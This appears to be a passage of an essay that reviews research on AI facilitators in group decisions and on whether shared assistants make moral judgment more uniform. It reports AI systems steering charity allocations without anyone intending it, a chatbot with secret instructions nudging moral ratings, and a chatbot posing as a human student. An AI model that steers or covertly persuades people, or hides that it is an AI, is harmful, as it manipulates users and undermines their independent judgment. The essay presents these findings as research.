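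The first experiment compared three AI models as facilitators. The second, with 675 participants, compared groups facilitated by one of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with groups that had no facilitator. One version mainly summarized the discussion, while the other looked for problems, such as one person dominating or the group agreeing without giving reasons, and tried to fix them.

Neither version significantly increased agreement, perhaps because there was little room for improvement. In at least half of the discussions without a facilitator, the members ended in complete agreement. But the facilitators seem to have changed what some charities received:

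| Facilitator | Share for the Global Fund for Women, compared with no facilitator |
|---|---|
| Looked for problems | 5.5 percentage points less |
| Summarized | 3.8 percentage points less |

Parisi and colleagues call this algorithmic steering. It can happen without anyone intending it, as in one-to-one conversations. They suggest that the facilitators made unusual proposals seem more official by repeating them. In one group, a participant suggested splitting the money between two animal charities and giving nothing to a charity that houses orphans, but added that this could change. The facilitator restated the split, listing 0% for the orphans, and asked the group to confirm it. It also asked whether anyone wanted to argue for a "smaller symbolic percentage". Nobody did, and all three members accepted the split.

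The group had leaned toward animals from the start and might have reached the same result on its own. Repetition also doesn't fully explain the drop for the women's charity, because if it did, the version that mainly summarized should have had the larger effect. The steering analysis was exploratory, and with nine charities and two facilitators there were 18 chances to find a difference. The reported differences are probably too clear to be flukes (*p* < 0.001). But they are differences between final divisions, so part of the gap could come from groups that happened to care less about the charity before the discussion.

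In the first experiment, groups with a Gemini facilitator gave a larger share to the International Fund for Animal Welfare. This does not clearly show wider concern, because that experiment had no groups without AI, and the comparison is with different participants in the other experiment. The total was also fixed, so any extra money for animals had to come from another charity, which in the group described above was a charity for orphans.

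Participants preferred having a facilitator, and many of those who did said it made sure everyone was heard. But on a five-point scale, people felt about as heard with a facilitator (4.4) as without one (4.5). Messages were also no more evenly spread among the three members, even though the problem-spotting version invited quieter members to speak on about 250 occasions. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". If people in the chat can mistake a polite summary for an equal say, they are unlikely to notice that the orphans had no say.

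### When an AI relays a dissenter's view

Some people take part in a decision but are afraid to disagree. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI could help them by passing on their views anonymously. They put 96 Koreans into groups of four and randomly assigned one member of each group to play a junior employee and the other three to play seniors. The groups made decisions such as whom to promote. Instructions led the seniors to favor a safe choice and the junior a bold one, and the seniors would later decide whether the junior received a bonus.

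Every group made one decision without AI and another with one of two AI systems. In one system, a chatbot based on GPT-4o regularly argued against the majority. In the other, the chatbot did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know the junior could do this.

| Juniors' average rating, from 1 to 7 | No AI | AI argued on its own | AI also relayed the junior's views |
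|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors felt less safe and more marginalized when the chatbot relayed their opinions, although the relay was supposed to protect them. Interviews suggest this happened because some seniors ignored messages that came from an AI, so juniors watched the group dismiss their ideas. One junior had expected their opinion to get more recognition if the AI presented it, and felt intimidated when it didn't. When the chatbot made only its own arguments, seniors could ignore it without rejecting anything the junior had said, and the junior was no longer alone in objecting.

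Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation. Juniors with the relay had to follow the discussion, decide what to tell the chatbot and wait for its next turn, which came only after every eight messages. Several found this stressful or confusing. They also typed more than juniors without AI, but this difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Only about 12 juniors used the relay, and they were defending a position the researchers had assigned them, so the results may not apply to members of marginalized groups speaking about their own lives. *Conversational agents enhance women's contribution in online debates*, an earlier study set in Afghanistan, gives more reason for hope, at least about participation.

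Neither system gave the juniors much power. In *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee and Lee (2026) report that the final decision matched the seniors' preference in 80% of cases across all conditions. They argue that hiding a dissenter's identity can protect them but also denies them credit for the idea and the sense of having said it.

If a group ignored a chatbot that spoke for an animal or an unborn person, they would not feel slighted, but they would still lose the argument and could not make it again themselves. The students with the empty chair may have taken Tony more seriously because they read his views aloud themselves, and a human facilitator then asked whether the group should take his concerns into account. They also had no bonus to award or rank to defend. A group that wants to consider those who cannot attend might therefore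 do better to have a model prepare their case and a person argue it.

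## Would shared assistants make moral judgment more uniform?

A mediator brings together the views of people in one group, and an assistant could do the same for millions of people who consult it separately. The effect on moral concern depends on whether different models give similar moral answers, whether the people who use them become more alike, and whether the view they come to share extends concern to more beings or fewer. The answer to one of these questions does not determine the answer to the next.

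### How similar are the models?

The best-known claim about similarity in AI output comes from creative writing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models 50 times each for a metaphor involving time. They reported that the answers fell into two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver, and warned of a long-term threat to human creativity.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 other models. About 80% of the answers compared time to a river. A sculptor (18%) and a pickpocket (16%) appeared more often than a weaver (14%), and some answers gave more than one image. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested.

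Schaeffer and colleagues mainly object that Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer's team looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, and 20% to 32% of these pairs still passed the original similarity threshold. Pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so some similarity remains unexplained. Many people might also compare time to a river, but neither team collected human answers for comparison.

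In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) collected moral judgments on 500 short cases from people and from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. The table shows how closely pairs of people and pairs of models agreed, where 1 is complete agreement. Where judges could choose several principles, the figure is the number of principles both judges chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose.

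| | People | Leading models |
|---|---|---|
| Final verdict | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Principles that make an act wrong | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Principles that bear on an excuse | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Why an excuse is good or bad | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Why a treatment is fair or unfair | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The models agreed with one another only slightly more than people did about verdicts, but much more about the principles behind them. Each case had three human judges from a pool of only five, so a wider public would probably disagree more than these judges did. But four smaller models, all from Google's Gemma family or based on it, agreed with one another less than people did about what makes an excuse good or treatment fair.

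*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models with Reddit commenters on 1,618 everyday dilemmas. Each dilemma had about 32 human judgments on average, and the researchers asked each model for the same number. The ten most common values made up 82% of the values the models mentioned, compared with 35% for the commenters. Autonomy alone accounted for 22% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the commenters'.

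Combining several models into a panel barely helped. The share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the commenters' share by an average of 22 percentage points for the panel, compared with 25 for the best single models. If the models had erred in different directions, combining them should have canceled out much more of the error. Using models from another country may not add much variety either. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that American values persist in Chinese models.

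### Do users become more alike?

People who use similar models may not become more alike, since they may ignore the advice or steer their conversations in different directions. The clearest evidence of convergence concerns writing. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment with 118 people from India and the United States, in which AI suggestions led Indian participants to adopt Western writing styles and changed what they wrote about their own culture. But the experiment did not measure moral judgments, and someone can describe a festival in an American style without adopting American views about whom to help.

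Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, came closer to testing moral convergence. They had 200 American adults advise strangers on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in a city where one's partner does not want to live. Before writing their advice on the second dilemma, participants either read a fixed AI-written list of considerations or discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The assistants had instructions to help people think without recommending anything. After each dilemma, participants filled in a questionnaire about their values.

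Compared with people who had only read the list, users of all three assistants gave more priority to personal values, such as achievement, relative to social ones (d = 0.37 to 0.51). The difference had almost disappeared by the next dilemma. Despite this shift, Rahman and colleagues detected no convergence in people's values or in the advice they wrote. This is possible because an equal shift in everyone changes the average but not the differences between people. The advice also contained words and ideas from each person's own conversation, which may have helped keep it varied.

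The study could easily have missed a modest convergence, because it takes more people to detect a change in spread than a change in the average. With 50 people in each of two groups, a simple comparison would reliably detect only a fall of about a third or more in the standard deviation. It would detect the halving in the example of Ana, Ben and the others, but would probably miss a fall of 10%.

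The scores are relative, so the score for social values can fall even when people care about others as much as before. The shift toward personal values therefore may not mean that concern narrowed. The social score also combines concern for others with respect for tradition and security, and none of the dilemmas involved an excluded group.

The Hong Kong chatbot pulled moral ratings toward the middle of the scale, but it had secret instructions to do so. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) reports on political discussions in which an AI suggested messages that participants could send, edit or ignore. Individuals' use of AI was not associated with changes in opinion diversity. There is evidence that AI makes writing more alike, but none of these experiments tested whether ordinary use makes people's views of an excluded group more alike.

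### Would the shared view count more beings or fewer?

*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, 2026) is the large study most relevant to the moral views people might end up with. Aliah Zewail and colleagues had models predict how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire about six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (fair rewards for merit), loyalty, authority and purity. They compared the predictions with answers from 90,802 people.

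Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* that AI models, including OpenAI's, Meta's and Google's, overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States and Australia and underestimated it in non-Western countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models still underestimated moral concern in non-Western populations when the researchers translated the questions into local languages such as Arabic and Urdu, and when they used a different theory of morality with data from 63 countries. The main survey was online, so it may have reached unusually educated or globally connected people, but this alone seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

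The study measured how models predict other people's values, not whose interests they take into account, but its findings could still bear on human concern. In UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail says the models portray non-Western nations "as less morally concerned than they actually are". Someone who asks an assistant what Moroccans value might conclude that Moroccans care less about right and wrong, and might then care less about them. This is a guess, because nobody in the study read the models' answers.

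The result also suggests that models have trouble representing moral variety. Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues' *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) similarly found that models' answers did not reflect the moral differences between countries in international surveys. If assistants do draw people toward a Western outlook, people might give more weight to distant strangers but less to ancestors, sacred places or members of an extended family. Singer would not count less concern for a sacred mountain as a loss, but many people would disagree.

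In the Reddit study, commenters invoked inclusivity 41% more often than the models did, while the models relied heavily on autonomy. An adviser that stresses autonomy may tell people they are free to decide whom to help, without questioning whom they exclude. However, these were mostly everyday disputes, where inclusivity could mean inviting a cousin to a wedding. The models' tendency to follow custom suggests that a shared view of animals would benefit dogs more than chickens.

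### When models learn from their own users

Even a small convergence could grow if each new model learns from people whom earlier models have influenced, and the writing and ratings that developers train models on may already reflect that influence. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) adds that developers increasingly use models to write training data for new models. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that such a feedback loop could lock a whole population into a false or harmful belief.

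Their mathematical model has one AI and *N* − 1 people who are all trying to estimate the same number. In each round:

1. Each person makes a new but imperfect observation of the number.
2. The AI learns what everyone currently believes and gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁.
3. The AI announces a combined estimate, and each person gives it a weight of λ₂.

The announcement partly repeats what people told the AI, but they treat it as independent evidence and so count their own opinions twice. Each unit of confidence in the AI's estimate passes through all the users and returns to the AI as (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. If this product is 1 or less, everyone eventually finds the true number. If it is greater than 1, confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so early errors are never corrected and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer.

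With 100 people and one AI, weights just above 0.1 are enough to lock in a belief. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so it doesn't follow that a popular assistant could lock in a belief with almost no trust. Their model also assumes that people never talk to each other and never realize that the AI is repeating them. And there may be no correct number for how much foreigners should count morally. In that case, we can conclude from the model only that people could become much more confident in a shared view than their reasons justify.

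The researchers also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with different opinions. These simulated people consulted an authority, played by the same model, that knew only the group's beliefs. On all four topics, which included population decline and a Supreme Court ruling on campaign finance, opinions converged toward one end of the scale. In a simulation, then, an authority that only summarizes a group's beliefs can push the group to an extreme. But the simulated people had instructions to trust the authority and received no new evidence. They were also copies of one model, which may have made agreement easier.

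Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in messages that 167,062 users sent to ChatGPT over a year. Variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. It also turned downward after each of the three model updates they could test, as one would expect if newer models fed people's own ideas back to them.

The timing is suggestive, but Qiu and colleagues do not know why variety fell. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures of variety declined after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The measures also track subjects more than opinions. Users who all ask about immigration but completely disagree about it would count as less varied than users who ask about many subjects.

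### What would an older assistant have preserved?

The danger of lock-in is easier to see with views that most people have since abandoned. In an earlier project, *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models on text from each century between the 13th and the 21st, inclusive, to stand in for people of the time. They cite the abolition of slavery as an example of moral progress that worked against lock-in.

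If people in 1700 had had an assistant trained on the writing of their own century, it would have learned mostly from people who could write and publish, and hardly at all from people who were enslaved. The people who rated its answers would have preferred ones that fitted their own views. The assistant might have told a slave owner who asked for moral advice that slavery was lawful and customary but that cruelty was wrong. That advice could have prevented some beatings while making slavery itself look like a settled question.

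*ProgressGym* includes a test of this kind of influence. The researchers use a model to represent people and, for each century in turn, train it partly on an AI's answers and partly on text from the next century. They then check whether the model's values have kept up with actual history. One weakness is that the historical models started from Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern text, so they may contain information about how values later changed. Another is that the test counts any move toward the values of later centuries as progress. If people became more hostile to foreigners over a century, an AI that sped up the change would get a better score.

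The imaginary owner also shows why uniformity could be good or bad. An assistant that gives everyone similar answers could moderate the most exclusionary views. Someone who despises a minority may have only like-minded friends, but the assistant would give them the same objections it gives everyone else. The most hostile people may do a large share of the harm, so improving their views could be worth some loss of concern among the most inclusive.

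But the people who first argue for including a group are often a small minority. If 5% of a town opposed slavery, someone who asked 100 neighbors would hear roughly five objections, while an assistant that always gave the most common answer would never object. The models in the Reddit study behaved somewhat like that assistant. When commenters were almost evenly divided, even the best models often gave one verdict, usually that the conduct was acceptable.

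If shared assistants had existed during slavery, its opponents could still have spoken up, and an assistant might have helped them write better pamphlets. But their readers would all have had the same polished defense of slavery at hand. Uniformity would also weaken minorities who want to exclude more people, and most unpopular moral views are probably not ahead of their time. Raising the minimum level of moral concern mainly helps groups whose exclusion most people already reject, while losing dissent mainly hurts beings whom hardly anyone defends yet. Whether uniformity is good for concern on balance depends on which of these exclusions does more harm.

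### Personalized and plural assistants

One way to avoid uniformity is to give each person an assistant that fits their own values, and people would probably like this. In an experiment with 1,000 participants, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, 2025) found that people preferred assistants that shared their opinions and considered them more trustworthy, competent and persuasive. But such assistants could preserve people's differences by reinforcing them. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalization would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones, and that beliefs can lock in regardless of how many people are involved.

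Another option is to make one assistant give more varied answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased the variety of models' writing. This takes little effort and does not require a new model. A user could ask for the strongest case against their own moral view, though people with the most exclusionary views may be the least likely to ask.

To build variety into the system, Russo and colleagues counted how often people mentioned each of 60 values in dilemmas on a given topic. They then drew random sets of values in proportion to those counts and had a model judge by each set in turn. This brought the models' judgments 64% closer to the commenters' and increased the variety of values by 13%. But a value that people rarely mention would rarely appear in these sets, so the method reproduces the public's blind spots along with its disagreements. A user who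 receives only one answer also would not see the variety.

An assistant could also ask questions and leave the answers to the user. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans, who discussed policies such as work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Before the discussion, some spent seven minutes with a neutral chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others wrote answers to similar questions alone or watched an unrelated video.

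An AI judge that scored reasoning and respect rated discussions higher in groups that had used the chatbot than in groups that had watched the video (d = 0.31). Right after the exercise, chatbot users also reported slightly more empathy for their opponents than people who had reflected alone (d = 0.15). The chatbot did not seem to push people toward a particular side, since opinions changed by about the same amount and in the same direction in all conditions.

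However, opinions converged most in the groups that had used the chatbot. During discussion, the distance between the two most extreme members of these groups shrank by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.45 in groups whose members had reflected alone and 0.37 in groups that had watched the video. These differences are small and may be due to chance. If they are real, an AI can make people's opinions more alike without supplying any of its own, though convergence after a better discussion is less worrying than convergence on an assistant's default answer.

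A more direct way to protect dissent is to have the AI disagree. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025), 217 students discussed whether a self-driving car should protect its passenger, protect pedestrians or choose at random. Some groups had three students, while others had two students and a supportive or contrarian chatbot posing as a third. Most students did not realize it was an AI.

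The researchers conclude that the contrarian chatbot modestly broadened the students' moral language. The main change was in words related to care, which made up 8.25% of what students wrote with the contrarian chatbot, 7.84% without AI and 7.25% with the supportive chatbot. Care was already the most common moral theme in every group, so this looks more like extra emphasis on a familiar concern than a wider range of concerns. The supportive chatbot improved the quality of argument more, raising the share of claims that students qualified or backed with reasons from 76% to 86%. With either chatbot, changes in students' final choices depended mainly on their starting positions.

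The contrarian had a general instruction to question ideas and offer alternatives, which did not specifically direct it to speak up for anyone the students had overlooked. A better test for breadth of concern would instruct it to raise the interests of anyone the group had not mentioned, then measure how much weight the students gave those interests.
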